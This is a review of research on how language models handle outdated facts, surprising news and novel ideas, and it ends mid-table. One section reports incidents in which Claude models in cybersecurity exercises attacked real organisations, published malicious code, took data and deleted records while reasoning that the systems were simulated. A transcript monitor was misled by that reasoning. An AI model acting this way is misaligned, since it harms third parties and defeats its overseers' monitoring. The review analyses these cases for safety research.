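In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a fact had changed since a model's knowledge cutoff. They took 1,342 facts from Wikidata, a public database, about who heads governments, coaches teams, chairs organisations and owns companies. They turned these into 3,511 questions, each with a year, such as "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?"

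A fact counted as changed if the person or company in place at the model's cutoff differed from the one in place in April 2026. The label therefore depends on the model. Llama 2's cutoff is September 2022, before Josh Shapiro replaced Tom Wolf as governor, so this fact counts as changed for Llama 2 but not for a model with a 2024 cutoff.

The researchers tested six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded each model's vector at the first word of its answer, trained a probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%. With questions about all years, the probes had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98, but the year in the question would reveal the answer. The researchers therefore used only questions about years after the model's cutoff year, which lowered the AUROC to between 0.80 and 0.93.

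Methods based on confidence or correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, close to guessing. These included measuring how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, and how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. A model trained on thousands of pages that name Wolf as governor can be expected to give his name confidently, because those pages still agree with each other after Shapiro took office. When a fact had changed and the models named the former holder, they were more confident than in their median correct answer 31% of the time.

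Elbadry and colleagues also simulated a system that could check only 20% of its answers against the database. These are the shares of changed facts that it found under different ways of choosing what to check:

| Method of choosing | Changed facts found |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| A probe for correctness | 29% |
| Uncertainty about the first word of the answer | 45% |
| How often the fact changed before the cutoff | 49% |
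| The probe for changed facts | 63% |

The researchers conclude that models encode whether their knowledge is likely to be out of date. However, these small models often had no relevant knowledge to go out of date. Between 14% (Qwen2.5 7B) and 48% (Gemma 2 9B) of their wrong answers about changed facts named a real earlier holder. Most of the rest were probably invented, although some may have been real holders missing from the records. The models also seem to have invented most of their answers about unchanged facts. That would make low confidence common for both changed and unchanged facts, which is another reason confidence performed so badly. The probe is better described as predicting whether a fact has changed than as detecting whether a particular model's knowledge is out of date.

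### Predicting a change the model never saw

A model can't know about a change that happened after its training text ended, so the probe must be reading something else. The obvious candidate is how often such facts change. The baseline in the table estimates the chance of a change from a fact's history:

s = 1 − e^(−ρt)

Here ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff, and t is the number of years since the cutoff. If a club changed its coach five times in ten years, ρ is 0.5 and the chance of a change within two years is 63%. For a company that changed owners once in 20 years, the chance is 10%.

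This formula uses nothing from inside the model. On the 92% of questions whose facts had changed at least once before the cutoff, it had an AUROC of 0.709, far better than the confidence-based methods but below the probe's 0.905. The probe also beat the formula within each of the four kinds of fact, so it was doing more than distinguishing coaches from owners, who change less often.

The probe therefore uses more information than the past rate of change, but the model need not know about the change itself. A good human forecaster would also consider how long someone had been in the job, whether an election was due and whether anyone was already discussing a successor. By September 2022, for example, Wolf was near the end of a second term and could not run again. A model could have learned all of this before its cutoff. This seems the most likely explanation, and it fits another result. Using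 a public text collection as a stand-in for the models' training data, the researchers counted how often each fact appeared near a date. The probe's AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most dated mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest. The training data may also have included some later text, since stated cutoffs are often inexact.

A better baseline would be a classifier trained on everything publicly known before the cutoff, including terms of office and scheduled elections. If the classifier performed as well as the probe, the internal signal would amount to an ordinary forecast, though a useful one.

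Elbadry and colleagues argue that the signal is specific to each model. They asked pairs of models the same questions about facts that had changed between the models' cutoffs. In at least 97.5% of cases, the probe gave a higher score for the model with the earlier cutoff, which came before the change. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each probe was trained on labels based on its own model's cutoff. A probe trained to flag changes after September 2022 should give a 2023 change a higher score than a probe trained to flag changes after June 2024, whether or not either model represents its own cutoff. Training a probe on one model's activity with the other model's labels would help separate these explanations.

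It is also unknown whether the models use the signal. Elbadry and colleagues ran a removal test on a different direction in the models' activity, calculated from the average difference between outdated and correct answers about heads of government. Removing it changed none of Llama 2's 300 answers and at most 9% of the answers from three other models. They conclude that the models store the result of weighing rival answers but don't use it to respond. But this direction shares less than 2% of its variance with the probe's, so the test provides almost no evidence about the signal that the probe reads.

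### The year a model states and the year its grammar implies

A model could allow for outdated facts if it had an estimate of how much time had passed since its cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, measured which year a model treats as current in two ways. The first was to ask directly, with questions such as "As of today, what is the year?" The second used verb tense, by measuring the probabilities a model assigns to the next word after "In [year] there". After "In 1960 there", "was" and "were" are much more probable than the present and future forms. For years the model treats as present or future, "is", "are" and "will" are more probable. The verb-tense year is the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" together are more probable than "was" and "were" together.

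Models learn the verb-tense year and the stated year at different stages of training. In 13 models without post-training, the verb-tense year was, on average, within about ten months of the end of the training text. The stated year was unreliable at this stage. One version of OLMo2, an open model, gave answers that varied by many years depending on how the question was worded. After fine-tuning on example dialogues, it answered 2023 every time.

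The researchers then tried to change both years with a system prompt that gave the current year. They did this for each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250, using a 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 that they had fine-tuned on dialogues with a dated system prompt. The stated year matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases, and the verb-tense year in only 1.7%. Some examples:

| Year in the system prompt | Stated year | Verb-tense year |
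|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2022 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2024 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2023 |

The 1.7% figure exaggerates the problem for ordinary use. It represents six matches across the 351 years tested, and all six must fall between 2019 and 2030 because the verb-tense year never left that range. The model therefore matched about half of the 12 tested years near its cutoff. People mostly use models within a year or two of the cutoff and don't need them to write as if the year were 2223.

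Larger models also updated the stated year more readily than the verb-tense year, but the gap varied with no clear relation to model size. Qwen3.5 9B matched the stated year 100% of the time and the verb-tense year 1.1% of the time. Qwen3.5 27B matched them 100% and 53.3% of the time, the highest verb-tense result of any model prompted this way. Gemma 3 27B matched them only 30% and 26% of the time.

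A date in the system prompt may therefore stop a chatbot from denying what year it is, as some deployed chatbots have done, without fully changing how it writes about time. Models showed a similar gap in the tests with invented adjectives, which they could classify without applying the rule. However, the tense of one verb is a narrow measure, and a model that gets it wrong might still reason well about dates.

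The verb-tense signal also depends on the text stating a year. van Adrichem and colleagues gave OLMo2 models phrases such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to an event in 2026. The models favoured the past tense even for events after their training text ended in 2023, perhaps because sentences of this form usually describe past events. A model can therefore treat "2026" as the future while writing about an event in 2026 as if it were over. News reports often leave out the year, so a model that relied on this signal would miss many new events.

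Models' answers about recurring events also gave a poor estimate of the current year. The researchers asked about the most recent instance of 18 recurring events, such as which city last hosted the Winter Olympics. Before post-training, OLMo2 models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff only 4% of the time, and a real but older answer 81% of the time. Fine-tuned versions gave the current answer 25% of the time and declined to answer 54% of the time. A model can therefore be out of date even about the period its training text covers.

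Unlike the signal for changed facts, the verb-tense signal clearly affects what the model writes. In OLMo2-7B, the researchers found a single direction in the vector for the year that largely controls the tense. Replacing its value with the value from a different year usually changed the verb to suit that year. Doing the same with a random direction gave the expected verb only 14% of the time, the share of cases where the verb didn't need to change. They found no such consistent mechanism behind the stated year.

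### Familiar names and the default "I don't know"

Researchers have also found signals that influence whether a model answers. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for these signals with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's vector into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

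In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, one feature responded to the film title "12 Angry Men", and another to the invented title "20 Angry Men".

When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they removed that feature's direction from the model, it declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model give invented details about Wilson Brown, a fictional basketball player. The "unknown" feature seems to work partly by weakening the link between the name and the later components that retrieve facts about it.

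Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. A group of features that makes the model decline to answer is on by default. A well-known name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features that switch this default off, so the model answers. An unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, leaves the default on. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model consistently answered that Batkin plays chess. The model can also make up an answer without this intervention, when it recognises a name, which switches off the default, but has no other information about the person.

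This mechanism can help models recognise new things that have new names. Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 songs released after the models' cutoffs and found that the "unknown" features were active more often and the "known" features less often. However, some of the titles may have appeared in the training text.

But a name's familiarity doesn't show whether a development is new. An obscure village with an unfamiliar name can be centuries old, and a famous politician can do something unprecedented. In the second case, the familiar name could switch off the default when it would be most useful. With the suspension of Claude Fable 5, "Anthropic" would be familiar to Claude Opus 5 but "Fable 5" probably would not, and these experiments don't show which name would influence the answer more.

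The features also have less effect on what a model reports about itself. When asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes", and strengthening the name features shifted its answer only slightly. The model may still have the information but apply a badly placed threshold, since it might lean towards "yes" less strongly for unknown names than for known ones.

### Facts supplied in a prompt

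Retrieval gives a model new facts as text in its input. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly a model holds facts supplied this way. They used several kinds of false facts, including invented news from after the model's cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. They either stated the fact in a system prompt or trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents consistent with it.

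Both methods led the model to use most of the facts in related tasks. A probe trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones also mostly classified the implanted facts as true. But when another model argued against a fact, or the prompt told the model to rely on its own judgement, the model often abandoned facts from the system prompt while keeping most facts from training. The probe results gave little indication of this difference, so a positive reading from a truth probe is weak evidence that a model will maintain a claim when challenged.

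A model that gives up a false claim when challenged is also responding correctly. Researchers would need to challenge true reports of surprising events in the same way to find out whether models give up facts supplied in the prompt too easily.

Slocum and colleagues chose surprising recent events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and in the false versions these events had not happened. Before being trained on these versions, the model declined to answer about half of the questions. When it did answer, it often agreed with the false version, treating it as more plausible that the event had not happened.

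Slocum and colleagues also warn that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean disbelief. They trained a stricter probe that could distinguish most implanted falsehoods from facts, though not the invented news from after the cutoff. The probe may have partly detected style, since the artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. A probe for new developments could likewise learn to detect such wording rather than novelty.

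### Do models hold a signal of novelty?

Models hold information that their answers leave out, and some of it would help them recognise new developments. But each of these signals covers only part of the problem. One predicts which facts are likely to have changed, another indicates whether a year is in the past or the future, and a third indicates whether a name is familiar. An unprecedented use of export controls might trigger none of them, because it has no history of changes, a report of it need not mention a year, and all the names could be familiar.

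A signal of how odd an event is would be more relevant. Lepori and colleagues found directions in models' activity that separate probable, improbable and impossible events. These distinctions appear in the same order as models get larger, as training proceeds and from one layer to the next. Models separate inconceivable events from the rest first, and improbable events from impossible ones last. This last distinction, which matters most for judging strange but true news, is therefore the hardest for models to form.

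Probes for new categories are also hard to train, because they need labelled examples and nobody can collect examples of a category that doesn't exist yet. The best hope is that a probe trained on some kinds of change will work on others. Elbadry and colleagues extended their data to 18 kinds of fact and tested each kind with a probe trained on the other 17. The average AUROC of 0.82 is encouraging, but the added kinds of fact, such as honours and ranks, were still familiar ones.

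### From small models to frontier ones

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and none of it from a leading model of 2026. One reason is that these methods need access to a model's internal activity, which developers of closed models rarely give outsiders. Another is that the analysis takes a lot of labour. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it took several hours to understand the mechanism behind a single prompt of a few dozen words, and that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

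These signals probably carry over to other models. Features for known and unknown names appear in models from three developers, including one commercial model. The probe for changed facts worked best where dated text was plentiful, and larger models retain more of it. However, that study can't establish a trend with model size, because its six models also differ in cutoff date and in the number of questions available for testing.

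The gap between holding a signal and using it is much less likely to be the same in frontier models. Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening or removing the name features had weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma than in the 2-billion-parameter one, and the verb-tense results varied widely even within one family of models. Frontier models can also reason before they answer, whereas the models in the study of changed facts had to answer at once, in at most 25 tokens. A model that reasons first might work out that coaches change often and that it should look up the current one. A developer could test this by removing the signal from a frontier model and checking whether the model then searches less often for facts that have changed, but just as often for facts that have not.

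## What deployed systems have done when the news was surprising

Whether a commercial chatbot searches at the right moment has already visibly affected its answers. Between November 2025 and February 2026, users and journalists caught several chatbots denying real events or treating true reports as fiction. These cases are few and not a random sample, but most of the accounts describe what the system had access to, which helps narrow down what went wrong.

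### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it the date was 17 November 2025. The model, whose pretraining data ended in 2024, replied that he was trying to trick it. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, Karpathy then showed it news articles, images and Google search results. Gemini called them AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images.

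Karpathy had forgotten to turn on Gemini's search tool. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the headlines it had rejected, accepted the date and apologised, writing, "My internal clock was wrong."

The claims were the same before and after, and only the source of the evidence changed. Treating the two sources differently is defensible, because a user can fake a few screenshots much more easily than a large set of consistent web pages that the model chooses itself. If so, Gemini was right to require better evidence and to change its answer when it got some. But the "dead giveaways" count against it. If the images were genuine, as the headlines were, the signs of forgery it described were either absent or meaningless. The only source for this is Karpathy's own account of one conversation.

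### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

At about 2 a.m. in Caracas on 3 January 2026, US forces began an attack in which they captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Roughly eight hours later, a journalist asked the free versions of four services why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. These are the results, from Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*:

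| Service | Knowledge cutoff | Did it search? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | Yes, after replying that it had no record of the event | Correct, with 10 news sources |
| Gemini 3 | January 2025 | Yes | Correct, with 15 sources |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | September 2024 | No sign of it | Denied the event |
| Perplexity | Unknown | Unknown | Denied the event |

ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and added that Maduro was still in power. It attributed the question to sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, or people confusing sanctions and criminal charges with military action. ChatGPT falsely dismissed the raid and also partly force-fitted it, replacing it with the older tensions covered in its training text. Perplexity answered that such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios, and that Maduro remained president "as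 of late 2025".

The models' training cutoffs can't explain why two services failed and two succeeded, since no model's training text could have covered a raid from that morning. Wired, however, called the denials expected behaviour given those cutoffs. Claude began in much the same position as ChatGPT, replying that it had no information about an invasion and that none had happened as of January 2025, and then it searched.

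CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) argues that the denials were a product defect. When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question again on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they blame inconsistent decisions about when to search. Some readers commenting on Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reported correct answers from ChatGPT on the afternoon of the raid. CJR's explanation seems right, although OpenAI may have adjusted something in the meantime. It had also become easier to identify the question as one that needed a search, because by then the raid was the biggest news story in the world.

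A live search costs money and slows the answer down, so these services have automatic systems that decide which questions need one. The companies don't publish how these systems work, but a Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the service had classified the question as "likely fraud" and sent it to a lower-tier model. It isn't clear whether the question's content, its wording or something about the account triggered the label. If it was the content, the system put less effort into checking the report because the report was surprising, when a reader would want more checking.

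Within days of the raid, Republic World (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok the same questions about it and found that most answered accurately. But in April, *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, described a long argument in which ChatGPT would not accept that Maduro had been captured.

CJR also rightly points out the harm in a chatbot confidently blaming misinformation, which may persuade the user that the true reports were false. Answering "I have no record of this" would leave the user free to look elsewhere.

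Wired asked only about a real event, so its test can't distinguish chatbots that check reports from ones that accept them all. Claude and Gemini would probably have rejected an invented invasion, since they cited news reports instead of agreeing with the question.

### Search results treated as fiction

In February 2026 a user of Gemini 3 Pro published extracts from the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. This time the model had search results, and in at least one case the prompt stated the current date, 12 February 2026. Its reasoning still treated much of the news as invented:

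| Question | How the reasoning treated the results |
|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | Dates in 2026 and a second Trump term suggested satire or an alternate reality |
| Which language models are at the frontier? | GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 were speculative "future" models |
| Did the vice president host a talk show from the White House? | The results were almost certainly simulated, and the question was apparently a test |
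| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | The user wanted predictions or a fictional scenario, or the system clock was wrong |

Gemini's final answers were nearly always reasonable. For example, it correctly named Pete Hegseth as head of the Department of War. In the talk-show case, its plan was to answer as if the search results were real and to add a disclaimer only if necessary. The user complained mainly that the model wasted time and tokens on elaborate hypotheticals.

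So a system can dismiss a true report in its reasoning and still give the right answer. Anyone who scored only the answers would have recorded four successes. Gemini 3 answered correctly about Maduro, but Wired's article doesn't include its reasoning, so we can't tell whether it dismissed the news there too.

Stating the date helped less than one might expect. In its reasoning in the talk-show case, Gemini treated the date as further evidence of a test. This fits van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that a date in the system prompt more readily changes the year a model states than the verb tense it uses.

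One annoyed user selected these extracts and reported seeing the problem often, but didn't count the cases. The extracts still rule out one simple explanation of Karpathy's experience, that Gemini only needed a search tool.

### Why true reports looked false

The lack of a search partly explains Karpathy's case and explains ChatGPT's denial quite well. It can't explain the February extracts, where the model had the right pages, so there must be at least one other cause.

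One possible cause is the training text. A model has no internal clock, and the dates in its training data strongly influence which dates it treats as plausible (tianpan.co, 2026). In text that ends in 2024, nearly every page about 2026 is a forecast, a plan or a story, so a page that describes 2026 in the past tense is very likely to be fiction. That inference is correct throughout the training text and becomes wrong only when people use the model in 2026. This would explain why Gemini treated the dates themselves as suspicious in its reasoning. But every model trained on such text should have the same tendency, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported the Maduro raid without obvious trouble, so later training or the prompts must also matter.

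Another possible explanation is training to resist manipulation. Developers try to protect models against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of the model reading it. Such attacks often try to convince the model of something odd about its situation, so a model trained to resist them might become too wary of odd content in general. This could explain Gemini's reaction to both the images Karpathy supplied and the pages it found itself. This is a guess, because Google hasn't published what this part of the training contained.

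Gemini's written reasoning suggested a third cause, its suspicion that someone was testing it. Models have some grounds for this suspicion. Drew reports in *AI Evaluators Struggle with Models That Know When They're Being Tested* that they are getting better at telling when they are being evaluated. A model that has learned to spot tests may also see them where there are none, and if it believes the news is staged, further reports would do little to change its mind. However, a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what caused its answer, and Gemini may have brought up testing to explain a date that already looked wrong.

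These explanations could all be true, and fairly simple experiments could distinguish them. If the training text is the cause, removing the dates from the search results should remove most of the model's doubt. If the cause is wariness of manipulation, the model should trust the same page more when it comes from the developer than from a user or the open web. If the model suspects a test, making the conversation look more like ordinary use should reduce the doubt even with the dates left in. The published accounts of the Gemini cases include no such experiments.

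### Real systems treated as a simulation

Anthropic ran experiments of this kind in 2026, after its models had done real damage. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July. In September it disclosed a fourth incident and published a much longer analysis of the first three.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target computer and retrieve hidden information. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. A configuration error gave the models access anyway, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

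| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Almost always as simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | As a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records | As real, but part of the exercise |
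| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's data | As part of the exercise, but never as simulated |

Only the first two models dismissed reality as a simulation. The two versions of Opus came closer to force-fitting, because they reasoned as if an unrelated organisation had the familiar role of exercise target. For Opus 4.7, the real company had nearly the same name as the fictional one.

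Mythos 5 uploaded its package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Early on, it correctly reasoned that this would be a real and unacceptable attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that had certified the websites' identities and partly because the systems' calendars showed 2026. The research model likewise considered that it might be inside a "future-dated" replica of the world. Both made the same inference from the date as Gemini, but they could act on it. When security companies' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

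Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence at all by showing separate copies of the model each piece of computer output from the incident on its own and asking whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies labelled 79% of the outputs as real. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled only 1% as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27%. For the research model, the shares labelled as real were 66% in isolation and 31% in the original run.

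This is good evidence that context changed how the models read what they saw, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the original models didn't have to address it in their reasoning. The original models had also been told in their prompt that they were in a simulation, which was a legitimate reason to read ambiguous output differently. Anthropic doesn't report how often the copies labelled simulated output as real. If that rate was also 79%, the copies couldn't tell real output from simulated output either.

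In a second, more telling experiment, Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and edited the preceding output to make the internet look more clearly real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. Mythos 5 stopped trying to upload the package by its original route only when a line of output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

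The model's answers also moved in the wrong direction over time. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the upload, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, that share was near zero, although the evidence for a real internet had kept growing. The share jumped back to about 40% after the software condensed the conversation history for the second time. A model that was weighing the evidence would have become more confident that the internet was real, and a shorter history should not have mattered much.

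In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the systems were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew this, saying it had relied too much on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. It now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. If that is right, the talk of a simulation may have been more of an excuse than a mistake, and the case would be weaker evidence about whether models recognise reality. The unchanged behaviour in the second experiment supports this reading. The explicit line about a live host counts against it, since a model that didn't care whether the internet was real would have ignored that line too.

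Measurements of the model's internal activity don't settle the question. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated in its reasoning, the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. But the tool's output can be fabricated, and Anthropic considers the result only weakly suggestive.

Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, so a model that assumes a simulation when in doubt will usually be right during training. Anthropic suggests that this may have biased its models towards assuming a simulation elsewhere too, though it found no single root cause. It also compared Mythos 5 with a version given more training on when to respect boundaries, including tasks where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning,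 this version averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1.

### Why this error is the expensive one

Karpathy lost some time when Gemini denied the date. When Mythos 5 dismissed the real internet as a simulation, its malicious code ran on other people's computers, and it used stolen credentials to get into a security company's database. Wrongly concluding that something isn't real does far more harm when a model can act, because that conclusion also implies that nobody can get hurt.

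Even a small chance that its target was real should have been enough to stop Mythos 5. When asked, it first estimated that chance at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding in that case, it lowered the estimate to between 1% and 2%, or less. Suppose that attacking a real third party is 1,000 times as bad as failing the exercise. The attack is then worth the risk only if the chance that the target is real is below about 0.1%. Even at 1%, the expected harm is about ten times the expected benefit.

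The mistake can also spread to the systems meant to catch it. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems uses another model to review transcripts after the fact. When the transcript included Mythos 5's reasoning, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the claim that everything was simulated made them look harmless. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### By late 2026

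Models now have more recent training text. When Wired tested GPT-5.1, its cutoff was 15 months old. In December 2026, the cutoffs of the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models were less than half that age. Fewer events are now missing from a model's training text, but more recent cutoffs don't help with news that broke the same day.

A model needs search to do that, and automatic search was already a standard feature when ChatGPT failed. In January, OpenAI, Perplexity and Anthropic were all advertising access to current web pages. The result depends on how reliably a surprising question triggers a search, and the companies haven't published figures on this. Chat services also commonly insert today's date into the prompt. Developers who build on a model directly have to add both the date and the search tool themselves, so Karpathy's experience could easily recur in their products.

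Two tests from August 2026 seem to disagree about how well chatbots handle false claims. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Two days earlier, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) had reported that several models repeated misinformation about fake images, wars and the royal family, both before and after it published its corrections.

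Both results can be true, since the tests used different claims. State propaganda tends to follow familiar themes, and many outlets may already have debunked a given story. A newly faked picture may have only one correction online, and Full Fact's result suggests that one correction isn't always enough.

But both tests mainly measured whether models uncritically accept false stories, and ChatGPT made the opposite error about Maduro. A model could do well on false stories while still habitually denying real news, and that habit could even be part of why it does well. Repeating Wired's test on the next comparable event, with a few invented events mixed in, would be more informative.

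Anthropic's newer models seem to be better at recognising real systems. The company replayed the transcripts of the first two incidents to nine models and asked each, just before the decisive step, whether the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5.1 said they were about 65% of the time for one transcript and 79% for the other, the highest rates of the nine. Mythos 5 did so at most 22% of the time. In most of these replays, the models were judging another model's actions, which may be easier than judging their own.

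Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test can't measure how often models mistake a real situation for a simulation.

### From single cases to failure rates

A single well-documented case can show that a failure happens and rule out some explanations. For example, ChatGPT's correct answer on 5 January shows that its cutoff didn't make the denial inevitable. Estimating how often a system fails, or even ranking systems, takes much more evidence.

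Wired asked each service one question once. Chatbots generate their words partly at random, and the routing can vary too, so the same question may get a different answer if it is asked again. If all four services had the same 50% chance of denying the raid that morning, two denials would be the most likely result, with a probability of 38%. The test is therefore weak evidence that Claude and Gemini were better than ChatGPT and Perplexity, although the accounts of how each one searched make a real difference more plausible.

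Selection makes it even harder to infer from anecdotes how often systems fail, because people post the absurd denials and not the ordinary answers. If a million people ask about an event and one in 10,000 gets an absurd denial, that is still 100 denials to post. A much worse system that denied the event to one person in ten could produce the same few famous screenshots.

Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts in its review and found no further incidents as severe as the four it had disclosed. But in most of those runs the model probably had no chance to mistake a real system for a simulated one, and the number of runs in which it had that chance is unknown.

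The incidents also show that a single run can be misleading. In July, Anthropic noted that its research model, the most recent of the three it had examined, was the only one to stop after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic cautiously described this as consistent with more advanced models behaving better. In September, it replayed the run many times from the point of recognition, allowing up to ten further actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays.

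## Comparisons with experts: can models tell new research from old?

People could check Claude Mythos 5's mistake, because the computers it reached were either real or simulated. It is harder to settle whether a research idea is new, because any search can miss the one earlier paper that would prove it old. Dates are little help, since a recent paper can contain an old idea. Researchers therefore usually take experts' opinions as the standard. They ask a model how new each of a set of papers or ideas is, then compare its answers with experts' judgments of the same work.

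### How far experts agree

Experts' opinions about novelty are an unreliable standard. They depend on what each expert has read and on how closely they think an idea must match an earlier one to count as the same. Experts also disagree about when a new combination of known methods is an important contribution and when it is trivial.

Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, collected 6,410 papers submitted to the 2022 and 2023 meetings of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference whose reviewers had scored each paper's novelty. They discarded the 45% of papers on which any two novelty scores differed by more than one point. That figure somewhat overstates how much reviewers disagreed, because each reviewer scored technical and empirical novelty separately, and the filter also removed papers where those two scores were far apart.

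Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, had two experts choose the less obvious research question in each of 50 pairs. The experts agreed on 60% of the pairs. However, both mostly preferred questions from published papers, and two people with those preferences would agree on 49% of pairs by chance, so the experts hardly agreed on the exceptions to that preference.

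Benchmarks usually keep only the cases where experts agree, so the models in these studies faced easier cases than a working reviewer does.

### Scores that cluster in the middle

After further checks, Schopf and Färber had 1,381 ideas, of which they used 277 for testing. They gave seven models a short description of each test idea, along with the abstracts of an average of about 25 related papers, and asked for a score from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). The best model, GPT-5, had an average F1 of 17.2 out of 100, while choosing scores at random would give about 18.5. Schopf and Färber note that the models were typically only about one point off, with an average error of 0.93 for the best. But answering 3 every time would give an average error of 0.86.

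The models mostly answered 3 or 4. None correctly identified any of the 15 ideas in the lowest category, and GPT-5 also missed all 34 in the highest. They therefore gave unoriginal ideas some credit for novelty and treated highly original ones as ordinary advances. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026), a follow-up on the same benchmark, reported a best score of 17.1 and the same tendency towards middle ratings, though Gemini 3 Pro occasionally used the extremes.

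The scale may explain some of this. The models were told that a score of 1 means "All aspects already exist in prior work", which is true of very few submitted papers, so a model that applied the definition literally would rarely answer 1. But the reference scores came from averaging the reviewers' ratings of "novelty and significance" and sorting the averages into five groups, so a paper could be in the lowest group even if some of it was new. A literal model could still rank the ideas in roughly the right order, but Schopf and Färber don't report a ranking measure.

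The models matched the reviewers' explanations much more closely than the reviewers' scores. GPT-5's explanations included 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. But GPT-5 also added about as many points of its own as the reviewers had made, and a long enough list will include most of the right points even if the model doesn't know which ones matter.

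### Verdicts that depend on the wording

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, used more recent papers and a simpler question. From submissions to ICLR 2026, they selected accepted papers with ratings in the top tenth of their field, where most reviewers had praised the originality and none had disputed it. For comparison, they selected rejected papers with ratings in the bottom tenth, where most reviewers had disputed the originality and none had praised it. Six models read the abstracts, with experimental results removed, and decided whether each idea was novel enough for a top conference. All six had training cutoffs before the submission deadline.

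These are the average F1 scores for five of the models, where guessing would give 50 at most:

| Model | Standard prompt | Without the warning about trivial novelty | With five related abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5 | 73.9 | 80.2 |
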